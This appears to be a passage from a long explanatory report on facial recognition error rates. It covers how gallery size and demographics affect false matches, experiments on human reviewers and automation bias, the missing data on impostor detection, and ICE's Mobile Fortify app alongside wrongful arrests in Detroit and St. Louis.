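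The calculation rests on four simplifying assumptions:

- The person is not in the gallery. If they are, their own photo will usually score highest, and a system that returns only the best match will usually return the right one.
- Every pair of strangers has the same chance of matching. In practice the chance is higher for people of the same sex, age and origin, and much higher for relatives.
- Each comparison is independent of the others. A gallery that holds several photos of one lookalike breaks this assumption, because if one of them matches, the others probably will too.
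- The software compares the new face with each photo separately and applies one fixed threshold. NIST warns that some identification algorithms work differently, so the formula does not apply to them and only a test with a real gallery will reveal their error rate.

Dropping the second assumption shows how a gallery can magnify differences between groups. The rates for young men born in Poland and Ghana can be applied to two hypothetical galleries, one of 1,000 Polish men and one of 1,000 Ghanaian men. A Polish man who is not in the Polish gallery would have a 4 per cent chance of a false match, compared with 48 per cent for a Ghanaian man who is not in the Ghanaian gallery. No agency should run a search at such a low threshold, but a higher one would not necessarily close the gap.

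Even better software may still mistake close relatives for each other. Identical twins, who can fool the software, make up about 0.7 per cent of Americans, according to Grother's figures. When NIST searches its gallery of 12 million mugshots, some of the highest-scoring matches between supposedly different people are twins or siblings. Others are correct matches, because police records wrongly list one person under two names.

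### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

Grother says that a face search will succeed every time if the agency uses a recent, leading algorithm, has an unaltered photo of the person that is not too old, and takes a new image that falls within what he calls the "capture envelope". This is the range of conditions in which the software works as expected. For a standard portrait, he says the head can turn up to about 5 degrees to the side, tilt about 5 degrees up or down and lean about 8 degrees towards a shoulder. Blur, shadow, closed eyes and anything covering the face can also take an image outside the envelope.

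The best algorithms now work on far worse images. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They found him from photos taken in full profile, with his head tilted 55 degrees and in shadow, but missed him in some other poor images. The demonstration shows that such matches are possible, but it used only one man's face and so doesn't measure how often they succeed.

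A bad photo can cause false matches as well as the low scores that lead to false non-matches. Grother shows that both kinds of error can increase when the head is turned. Very low resolution can also produce a high score for two different people, as happened with an image of 32 by 24 pixels. A threshold that an agency chose using clear photos may therefore let through more false matches when the photos are poor. Police face this risk when they enlarge a small, blurred face from a security camera.

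In dim light, the software may not find a face, or may find too little detail to build the template it needs for a comparison. An airport can install lamps, but an agency that asks people to photograph themselves at home cannot control the lighting or the camera.

The age of the photo has a fairly small effect on accuracy for adults. The best algorithm does as well on mugshots taken 12 or more years apart as on mugshots in general, and the median false non-match rate rises only from 0.44 to 0.61 per cent. But the mugshots show only adults, and the Clearview AI results show that a teenager's face can change a lot in ten years. A system that relies on old photos therefore needs a good fallback check for young people.

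Old software can be a bigger problem than old photos. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. An agency that signs a long contract without updates may end up using software much less accurate than the version in NIST's latest results.

### The missing figures on impostors

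TSA introduced facial recognition partly to catch people travelling on someone else's document. The 99 per cent figures are little evidence of whether it does, because they come from people who were who they claimed to be. A gate that opened for everyone would score 100 per cent on the same measure without catching any impostors.

NIST's false match rates only partly show how well the systems would stop impostors. The rates come from what testers call zero-effort tests, in which the software compares people who are not trying to pass for each other and who mostly look nothing alike. An impostor can choose a document that belongs to a lookalike, wear a silicone mask or obtain a document with a morph, an image that blends two faces so that both people match it. Someone with a forged document that carries their own photo will pass the face comparison because the face does match, so catching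 them depends on whether the scanner recognises the forgery.

NIST has a harder test, with 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs that its staff chose for their difficulty. PCLOB reports that one IDEMIA algorithm got all 20 right and that a later version accepted one of the eight different-person pairs. Eight pairs are far too few to estimate an error rate, though one in eight (12.5 per cent) is close to the rate at which the Sydney officers accepted false photos. The result does show that the 0.001 per cent figure is not the right one for a determined impostor.

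CBP reports that by April 2025 it had used facial recognition to process 697 million travellers at the border and had caught more than 2,100 people using genuine documents that belonged to someone else, or about one in 330,000. Nobody knows how many others got through, so the count doesn't show what share of impostors CBP caught.

TSA has no count of the impostors it has detected and no estimate of those it has missed. It has not given PCLOB the results of any real-world test of how well its systems detect them. PCLOB judged facial recognition "very likely to be a positive contribution" to identity checks but, without this data, could not say how much security it adds. Operating data cannot show how many impostors were missed, because a successful impostor looks like any other accepted passenger. To find out, TSA would have to send testers through checkpoints with other people's documents,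 including some belonging to lookalikes, and count how many get past the software and how many get past an officer. PCLOB recommended that TSA test both the software and its officers this way and report the results to oversight bodies and the public.

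## Can a person who reviews the matches catch the machine's mistakes?

In experiments, people who review face matches catch most of the false ones. They miss more when the two faces are very alike, and these are the only false matches that get past a strict threshold. Reviewers also accept more of the software's mistakes when they see its answer before making up their own minds, and they wrongly reject some correct matches.

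### What 801 reviewers accepted and rejected

The DHS-funded experiment by Edakoth and colleagues tested people on real mistakes by commercial software. The researchers took passport-style photos of about 2,090 people and compared them using four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they calculated the thresholds that would produce false match rates of one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million.

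Those four thresholds divide false matches into three bands. A pair of strangers in the lowest band would pass only if the agency set a lenient threshold, while a pair in the highest band would pass even at a threshold that allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

The researchers picked the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band and added three genuine pairs, making 12 pairs for each algorithm. They asked 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison to judge the 12 pairs from one of the algorithms. The volunteers saw one pair at a time on a tablet, with no time limit, and answered on a seven-point scale from certain that the pair showed different people to certain that it showed the same person. The results below count "not sure" as "different".

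Volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the lowest band and 21 per cent in the highest. The middle band works out at about 10 per cent. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs, all of which the software had matched correctly. The researchers had chosen genuine pairs with unusually low scores, so reviewers would probably reject fewer honest people in normal use.

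At the strictest setting, the volunteers' detection rate fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent, and the share of false matches they missed more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection rates "dropped by more than half", but their results do not show this.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer could catch every false match by rejecting every pair. To separate skill from caution, psychologists measure both sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people, and response bias, which is how readily the person says "same" or "different" when in doubt.

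Suppose that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of likeness, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for genuine pairs and another for strangers. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the reviewer draws the line between "same" and "different". Researchers calculate sensitivity from two shares:

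*d*′ = *z*(share of genuine pairs accepted) − *z*(share of false matches accepted)

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. The volunteers accepted 67 per cent of genuine pairs, which is at 0.44, and 8.5 per cent of false matches in the lowest band, which is at −1.37. Sensitivity is the difference between the two positions, and guessing would give a score of zero. The volunteers scored 1.81 in the lowest band, 1.70 in the middle band and 1.24 in the highest.

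The volunteers leaned towards "different" in all three bands, but least in the highest. Edakoth and colleagues take this to mean that people applied a less cautious standard to those pairs. A simpler explanation is that the faces in those pairs looked more alike. The volunteers did not know which band a pair came from, and the researchers used the same genuine pairs to calculate the bias for each band. The measured bias would therefore fall whenever people accepted more false matches, even if their standard had not changed.

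### What a stricter threshold does to the reviewer's work

Suppose that software makes 10 million comparisons of different people, and that reviewers accept the same share of false matches as the volunteers did.

| Band of false match rates | False matches | Share reviewers accept | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 10.4% | 94 |
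| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 21% | 19 |

Another 10 pairs would score above the highest band. The experiment did not include such pairs, but if reviewers accepted 21 per cent of them too, about two would pass review.

If an agency set its threshold at the bottom of the lowest band, its reviewers would see all 10,000 false matches and let about 880 through. If it set the threshold at the bottom of the highest band, they would see only 100 false matches and let about 21 through. The stricter threshold would cut the final number of errors by more than 97 per cent, even though the reviewers would catch a smaller share of the false matches they saw.

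Even with no reviewer, the strict threshold leaves 100 false matches, compared with 880 for the lenient threshold with review. An agency therefore cannot make up for a lenient threshold by adding untrained reviewers. The strict threshold added few false non-matches on the good photos in this experiment, because all four algorithms had a false non-match rate of 1 per cent or less at every threshold.

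The example probably overstates how many false matches remain in each band, because the volunteers saw only the highest-scoring pairs. In other ways the experiment was easier than real work. The photos were sharp, frontal and evenly lit, and nobody was waiting in a queue. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". The researchers had also removed twins, and a national gallery of millions would contain closer lookalikes than a set of about 2,090 people.

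The results also differed by algorithm, although all four were about equally accurate. In the highest band, volunteers accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 per cent from the third and 29 per cent from the fourth, according to calculations from the paper's figures. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on much the same features as people do, which would make their mistakes harder for people to catch. This is plausible, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to that band, and some pairs appeared under two algorithms, so the ranking might have been different with other pairs.

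### How the software's verdict sways the reviewer

Unlike the volunteers in that experiment, an officer usually knows the software's result. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and look less hard for signs that it is wrong.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, were among the first to test whether a machine's answer influences people who are matching faces. They showed people pairs of faces with an on-screen label from a fictitious algorithm, which was right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and undecided for the rest. People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even when told to ignore it. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

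*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested that explanation with 376 volunteers in Maryland. Some saw 12 difficult pairs of faces with no label. Others saw the same pairs labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a computer or another person had made the decision. Half of these volunteers saw each pair with one label and half saw it with the opposite label, so any difference between the two halves' answers came from the label.

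| What volunteers were told | Pairs of strangers accepted | Genuine pairs accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 70% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 |

The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, so Howard and colleagues found no clear sign that people who saw labels examined the faces less carefully. The labels instead changed response bias, so people who read "same person" needed less likeness before they agreed. Sensitivity was lowest in that group, so a small loss of attention is still possible.

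Another person's decision swayed the volunteers as much as a computer's, although they were more likely to say they distrusted other people's judgement. The effect may therefore come more from seeing any earlier answer than from trust in machines. A working system is right far more often than these labels were, and officers who learn this may rely on it more heavily.

If labels had the same proportional effect on the hardest pairs in the Edakoth experiment, reviewers would accept about 28 per cent of them instead of 21. This rough projection may be too low, because people rely on the software more when faces are hard to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a larger effect when the faces were masked.

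*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three more recent experiments that used the decisions of real software, which was right about 93 per cent of the time. In the first, people's accuracy was 19 percentage points lower when the software was wrong than when it was right, and also lower than with no software. In the third, the gap between accuracy when the software was right and when it was wrong was 29 points.

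Extra information did little to help people spot the software's mistakes. Telling participants that the software was 95 or 70 per cent accurate made no significant difference to their performance. Showing them the similarity score beside the verdict raised overall accuracy by about one point because they agreed more often with correct verdicts, but they were no better at spotting wrong ones.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) let 80 people choose whether to see the software's verdict on whether two faces matched, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. People asked for the verdict on about a quarter of the pairs. When they did, they agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically, mainly because they accepted more of the correct verdicts. They were no better at spotting the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy did not improve either, because they made more mistakes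 on pairs where the software was right and they had not asked to see its verdict.

In most of these experiments, half the pairs showed different people. At a border, impostors are rare, so an officer may come to expect a match. In one of their January 2026 experiments, Kokje and colleagues set the share of different-person pairs at 50, 10 or 5 per cent. Participants were more inclined to answer "match" when such pairs were rare, though their accuracy did not change significantly. The rarest condition had only two different-person pairs among 40, too few for a reliable result. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) also found that participants were inclined to answer "match" when one pair in ten showed different people, which is still far more than an officer would meet at a passport gate.

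### What happens under time pressure

Officers at passport control may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds for each traveller. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the two faces matched, saw a simulated system's answer and could then change their own. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

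The system's verdict raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. It helped most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds, and they also changed their answers more often then. Participants would have scored 92.3 per cent if they had accepted every verdict, but they scored lower because they overruled the system when it was right.

They also followed the system when it was wrong. It made six mistakes, two at each viewing time. On those pairs, participants were less accurate after seeing the verdict than in their first answers, by 44 per cent at two seconds, 45 per cent at five and 31 per cent at ten. Time pressure seemed to make the problem worse, but with so few mistakes the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike an officer, the participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the verdict.

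Mueller and colleagues explain that, to do better than either the person or the system alone, the person must correct the system's mistakes and defer to it when the mistake is their own. That requires people to know when they are wrong. Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues could do this to some extent. When their first answer was correct but only a guess, they switched to a wrong verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they had been sure. Yet even their "definite" first answers were right only 74 per cent of the time, making them less reliable than the system's.

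People who defer to accurate software tend to score best with it. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people who trusted automation more gained more from the system's help. But a reviewer who accepts every result catches no mistakes, so an agency that measures only average accuracy could mistake deference for good review. In the same study, the average participant still did worse than the system alone, although a relatively skilled subgroup did better.

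### Choosing from a list of candidates

In many searches, the reviewer gets a list of similar faces instead of a decision on whether two photos match. The Australian Passport Office, like the US State Department, searches its stored photos for people who have already applied under another name. Australian staff then check the highest-scoring results (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*).

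In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues recreated this work with real passport photos. The software searched more than a million of them and returned the eight most similar faces for each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had up to 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

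| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff normally checked about 60 lists of possible matches a day, yet they did no better than untrained people. Length of service made no difference, as in the 2014 tests of passport officers by White and colleagues. In an independent test, the algorithm placed the right person among the top eight about 90 per cent of the time. White, Dunn and colleagues estimate that reviewers' errors could halve the accuracy of the whole system.

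Part of the difficulty is that faces age between photos. In an earlier experiment without a time limit, students got 45 per cent of the lists right for adults, whose two photos were nearly ten years apart on average, and 39 per cent for children. But people also did badly when the applicant was not in the list, so ageing cannot be the whole explanation. A search of a million photos turns up lookalikes that are hard for anyone to tell apart, the same effect that made the highest band difficult in the Edakoth experiment.

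The lists in this test contained the right person half the time. Real passport fraud is much rarer, at about one application in 400 by one estimate, and White and colleagues think staff may miss even more of it in practice.

Police searches carry the opposite risk, that a reviewer will pick an innocent person from a list that does not contain the offender. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's face from a surveillance camera with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. They did this for two robberies and could answer "none of them". In one task 74 per cent picked an innocent person, and in the other 57 per cent did.

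The researchers also assigned misleading details to the candidates at random. In the first task, each candidate came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to choose him. In the second task, the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes received 51 per cent of the wrong identifications, when an even split would have given him a third.

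Personal history affected the final choice, while the score did not. However, the first task used white faces and the second used black faces, and most participants were white, so the difference may have come from the faces rather than the details. Most participants also failed a memory check about what they had seen. Police officers might take more care, but their lists are usually longer and contain closer lookalikes.

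The layout of the list can also affect how often reviewers pick the wrong person. Italian police use a system that always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, and leaves the decision to the operator. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 180 untrained people on a copy of this system. When the target was missing, people wrongly picked someone from 28 per cent of the lists that showed the faces in a grid, compared with about 40 per cent when the faces appeared one at a time or in a column of four.

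This goes against a common finding from police line-ups, where witnesses who see one face at a time tend to make fewer false identifications. The difference may arise because witnesses work from memory, while these participants could call up the target's photo for comparison. The percentages had no significant overall effect on people's choices. But among those who saw one face at a time, false picks rose from 24 per cent without percentages to 52 per cent when the percentages were shown with an instruction to ignore them. Each group had only 20 people, and the wider pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

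### Do trained examiners do better?

The seven specialists in the Australian test judged about 20 percentage points more of the lists correctly than their colleagues did. These examiners investigate suspected fraud, compare faces in detail for much of the working day and in some cases give evidence in court. They did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say that the applicant was absent.

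That would make these examiners especially useful in police work, where a wrong choice can harm an innocent person. But they got three in ten lists wrong, and seven people are too few to show how good examiners are in general. The test also can't explain why they were skilled. White and colleagues point out that the office had no formal selection test, but people who were good at the work may have stayed in it, and examiners discuss cases and get feedback from each other.

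Training alone may not reproduce these results. Stewart and Kukucka write that research on face-matching courses has found small and inconsistent benefits. They also cite a 2023 US government audit, which found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Untrained staff across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Expertise does not remove automation bias either. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the order of computer search results before giving them to professional fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Face examiners might behave differently, but the fingerprint examiners had far more training than most people who review face matches.

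Howard and colleagues note that a forensic examiner may have weeks or months to study a face, while an airport officer has seconds. Forensic laboratory results therefore cannot show how well an officer at a gate would catch the software's mistakes.

### Combining independent judgements

People can add more when they judge the faces without seeing the software's answer and a fixed rule then combines the two judgements. People and software make partly different mistakes, so averaging their judgements can cancel out some of those mistakes.

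Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested combined human and machine judgments using existing results from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students. Each person had rated 84 pairs of faces on a five-point scale. The researchers converted an algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged them with each person's ratings.

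Accuracy here is the chance that a random pair of photos of the same person would be rated more likely to match than a random pair showing two different people. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The algorithm alone scored 0.947. Combining it with each person in turn gave an average of 0.962, but about a quarter of these combinations did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874.

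The result depended on how close the person and the algorithm were in accuracy. A person somewhat less accurate than the algorithm could still improve the result, down to a score of about 0.855. Below that, including the person's judgement usually made the result worse. When the researchers combined the judgements only for people above this limit and used the algorithm alone for the rest, the average score rose to 0.969 and no result was worse than the algorithm's own.

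In a second test, with 184 people and 20 difficult pairs, the algorithm alone scored 0.958. Combining it with every participant gave a lower average, 0.944, but limiting who took part raised the average to 0.975. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier study by Phillips's team that reached perfect accuracy by combining one facial examiner with an algorithm.

These gains may be smaller in practice. Phillips and colleagues chose each limit to get the best results on the same data, so it might work less well with new people or new photos. The algorithm in the main test dates from 2015, and fewer people would be close enough in ability to today's best software to improve on its results. An agency would have to test its reviewers to know whose judgement to include. It would also need a person to judge every pair, which at a passport gate would bring back much of the work the gate had replaced.

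## What goes wrong when officers treat a match as proof of identity?

A face search can give an officer a name for someone who has not said who they are. The name may be wrong, and checking it against evidence such as fingerprints or an alibi takes time. US immigration officers now run these searches on the street while deciding whether to hold someone. Detectives in Detroit and St. Louis had more time to check the names their searches produced, but still arrested innocent people.

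### How Mobile Fortify works

Mobile Fortify is a phone app for identifying people on the spot. CBP built the app, and officers use it both there and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States. An officer points the phone's camera at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. It displays the matched person's biographical details and any order to remove them from the country, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026). Officers can also point the camera at a person's fingers to search by fingerprint, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*.

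The comparison relies on CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which recognises passengers at airports. An officer on a street has no list of the day's passengers to narrow the search, so it has to cover a much larger collection of photos.

According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), which campaigns against ICE's Mobile Fortify app, ICE does not let people opt out of a scan, and the government keeps each photo for 15 years, even if it shows a US citizen. Travellers at a TSA checkpoint have the right to decline, and their photos are deleted quickly.

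User manuals for the app referred to more than 200 million images. The government databases behind it hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The two figures may count different things, since a database can hold several photos of one person and a search might not cover all of them.

With either number, the false match rate must be extremely low. The British police software described earlier wrongly matched about one pair of strangers in 6.6 million at a threshold of 0.80. The table applies that rate to three gallery sizes, including the 250 million records behind a version of the app for local police. The last column gives the false match rate needed to limit false matches to about one in 100 searches of people who are not in the gallery.

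| Photos searched | Average false matches per search at 1 in 6.6 million | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 30 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 250 million | 38 | 1 in 25 billion |
| 1.2 billion | 182 | 1 in 120 billion |

This is not an estimate of Mobile Fortify's errors, because the app uses different software, probably with a stricter threshold, and may show the officer only the best match. But with a stricter threshold, the app would also miss more people who are in the gallery, especially because officers can't control the light or the angle of the head when they photograph unwilling people outdoors.

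### What ICE says a match proves

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match in the agency's facial recognition app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner. 404 Media reported his statement in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

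A birth certificate has no photo, so it can't prove that the person holding it is the person it names. That is a reason to check further, but a face match has a weakness of its own.

For an officer to determine someone's immigration status from a face match, the photo on file must show the person in the street, and the attached record must be correct and up to date. Even software that never confused two faces would give the wrong answer about someone who had become a citizen if the record had not been updated since.

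The app's failure to find a match is also weak evidence that someone is in the country unlawfully. A person born in the United States who has never applied for a passport may have no photo in border or visa records.

According to EPIC, CBP does not treat a facial recognition match as definitive proof of identity. When there is a problem with a match, its staff check other sources, such as federally issued identity documents, which can correct the software's result. TSA does the same. ICE, by Thompson's account, instead accepts the match over the document.

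DHS, the parent department of all three agencies, defends its methods as constitutional. It says ICE uses technology to investigate crime "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests", according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). This defence does not cover what an officer should do when a document contradicts a match. DHS has also removed its directive on facial recognition (see the section on oversight).

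Scans can also clear people. A 23-year-old US citizen said that agents stopped him as he walked home from a gym in Chicago without identification. He said they put him in a car and handcuffed him before photographing his face, and a while later one of them remarked that he had papers. Ramm (2026) retells the account in *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies*. The man gave it to the news organisations Reveal and 404 Media, which reported that the agents appeared to have used Mobile Fortify. If so, the search may have shortened his detention.

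### Two wrong names in Oregon

A court case in Oregon gives the most detailed public account of Mobile Fortify failing to identify someone. In late 2025, ICE officers at an apartment complex in Woodburn watched a man get into a van and ran its number plate. The registered owner was on a list of targets, but the officers followed the van without confirming who was driving, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

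During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman known in the case as M-J-M-A- and searched for her with Mobile Fortify. The app returned only a "similar person", and the officer was not sure whether it was her. A second search returned someone else.

A CBP official testified that ICE's facial recognition app had given two different names for the same woman. Both were incorrect, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Because the names differed, an officer could tell that at least one was wrong even without knowing her real name.

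The officer did not simply accept the software's answer, as people with automation bias do, but another photo could not settle the doubt. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that nothing short of fingerprinting would provide certainty. Even fingerprints can identify a person only if the government already has them on file under the right name.

The officers had also used unreliable software to choose where to go. An app called Elite showed them a map of people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, so the map could include people who had immigrated lawfully and later become citizens. One officer testified that the app's leads were generally "not accurate". Another agent said his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which gave officers a reason not to spend long on a doubtful identification.

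Officers were already holding the woman when they ran the facial recognition search, so the error did not cause her detention, and the case is weak evidence that false matches lead to arrests. It is much stronger evidence against calling the results definitive, because the app produced two names for one face and the officer using it could not tell who she was.

Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction on 4 February 2026 and explained it in a longer opinion on 27 February. The evidence showed a pattern of officers making arrests without a warrant and without assessing whether each person was likely to flee, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Government lawyers argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director had solved the problem by telling agents to make and record that assessment. The judge doubted that the memo matched what officers had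 been doing.

The injunction concerns arrests without a warrant. An officer could make the required assessment, comply with the injunction, and still rely on Mobile Fortify for the person's name.

### The Illinois lawsuit and the number of scans

In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago objected to DHS capturing and storing the photographs and fingerprints of residents who were not entering or leaving the country. The Illinois Attorney General argued that this and other enforcement policies broke federal administrative law and violated the state's rights under the Constitution.

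According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*, the state's complaint cites DHS policy documents that let agents use the app whenever they "encounter an individual or associates of that individual". Agents do not need to know whether the person is a citizen or have any particular reason to suspect that the person is in the country unlawfully.

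On 30 November 2026, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the state and city had not shown that they had the right to sue. They had filed four months after the enforcement campaign began, when many agents had already left Illinois, so their claims about future misconduct were speculative. Ellis said she did not condone the administration's actions and gave the state and city until 1 February to file again, according to Miller (2026), in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*. She told them to focus on policies that agents were still enforcing and that directly affected them. The dismissal does not decide whether the scans are lawful.

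Use of the app has grown. Illinois put the total at more than 100,000 uses since about June 2025. People who heard an ICE official, Matthew Elliston, speak at a conference told 404 Media he said the total had passed 200,000 by June 2026. If one use in 100 returned the wrong person, 200,000 uses would mean 2,000 wrong results. Neither total comes with a count of errors, so the real rate could be much higher or lower.

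Officers also scan people who are not immigration suspects. Mullin told Congress in June 2026 that DHS had used facial recognition on protesters. The department had found that some people at protests outside a detention centre in Newark had also attended protests in Oregon, NPR reported.

### A version for local police

ICE plans to let local police run similar searches. Under its 287(g) programme, ICE gives state and local officers some of the powers of immigration officers. In the programme's Task Force Model, these officers can make immigration arrests during ordinary police work, such as traffic stops.

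CBP released Mobile Identify, an app for local law enforcement officers, in October 2025. After a scan, the app displayed instructions either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement*. The app disappeared from Google's app store soon after 404 Media reported on it that November.

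In June 2026, 404 Media published details of what seems to be the same app under another name, the ICE Task Force Module, drawn from a privacy form that ICE had approved in September 2025. The app compares a face with more than 250 million DHS and State Department records. It then displays either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority, or a reference code that the officer can use to get more information from ICE.

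This design withholds some information from local police, which protects the privacy of the people they scan but may make human review harder. If officers see only an instruction or a code, they have no second photo to compare with the person's face. Someone at ICE would have to catch a false match without having the person in front of them.

Local officers do not give notice when they take the photo. ICE acknowledges in the form that officers may scan US citizens, and it plans to keep every photo for 15 years, including those that match no one. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR it was unclear whether officers must have a reason to stop someone before using the app. If they don't need one, they could scan any passer-by, and scanning more innocent people would create more chances of a false match.

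The number of potential users is large and growing. According to NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026), ICE deputised more than 29,000 state and local officers between January 2025 and October 2026, compared with the 11,600 deportation officers it employs directly. The number of agencies in the Task Force Model grew from 522 on the day ICE approved the privacy form to 2,067 on 1 December 2026.

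It is much less clear how many of these officers have the app. The form gives a launch date of September 2025, which led NPR to suggest that police were already using the app. But Ramm found no record that any agency had received it and no report of a scan by a local officer. DHS declined to tell NPR how police use it. Six Democratic members of Congress have proposed a law that would restrict Mobile Fortify and abolish the local version.

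### How a lead becomes grounds for arrest

Detroit police have used facial recognition since 2017. Since 2019, their policy has said that a match is only a lead and can't be the sole basis for an arrest. The policy also limits searches to suspected violent crimes and home invasions, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Even so, searches led them to arrest three innocent people, all of them black.

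The three arrests happened in much the same way. Software suggested a person whose photo resembled the suspect, and a detective put that photo in a line-up. A witness picked it, and the detective treated that choice as separate evidence.

In 2019, Robert Williams became the first of the three people the software misidentified. Michigan State Police searched for the face of a man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop, and the software returned an old driving licence photo of Williams. The state police warned in their report that the match was a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then showed a line-up of six photos to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but had not seen the theft in person. She chose Williams, and her choice became the basis for a warrant.

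The contractor could say only which photo looked most like the man in the video, and the software had already made roughly the same comparison. Before police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, nobody had asked him where he was at the time of the theft. Police held him for about 30 hours.

In Michael Oliver's case, also in 2019, the witness had at least seen the offender. A man had grabbed a teacher's phone and thrown it to the ground. A search using an image from the phone's video pointed to Oliver, and the teacher picked him from a line-up. Oliver had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video had no visible ones, so a detective who compared more than their faces would have had good reason to rule Oliver out.

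Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 is the clearest example of the lead-only rule failing, more than three years after it took effect. After a robbery and carjacking, a facial recognition search of video from a petrol station returned her 2015 police photo. The victim picked the same photo from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but nobody had described the robber as pregnant. According to her lawsuit, police also had access to a more recent driving licence photo. Police detained her for 11 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

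In the St. Louis area, Christopher Gatlin lost far more time to a similar mistake, spending more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Detectives were looking for the men who had beaten a security guard on a railway platform. They searched with an image of a man whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face, and the software suggested Gatlin. The guard had suffered a head injury and struggled to remember the attack. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police video showed a detective steering the guard towards Gatlin's photo after he had hesitated over others.

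Detectives had no other evidence that placed Gatlin at the scene. They started with a poor image, which made a false match more likely, and then relied on a witness who was in no condition to correct one.

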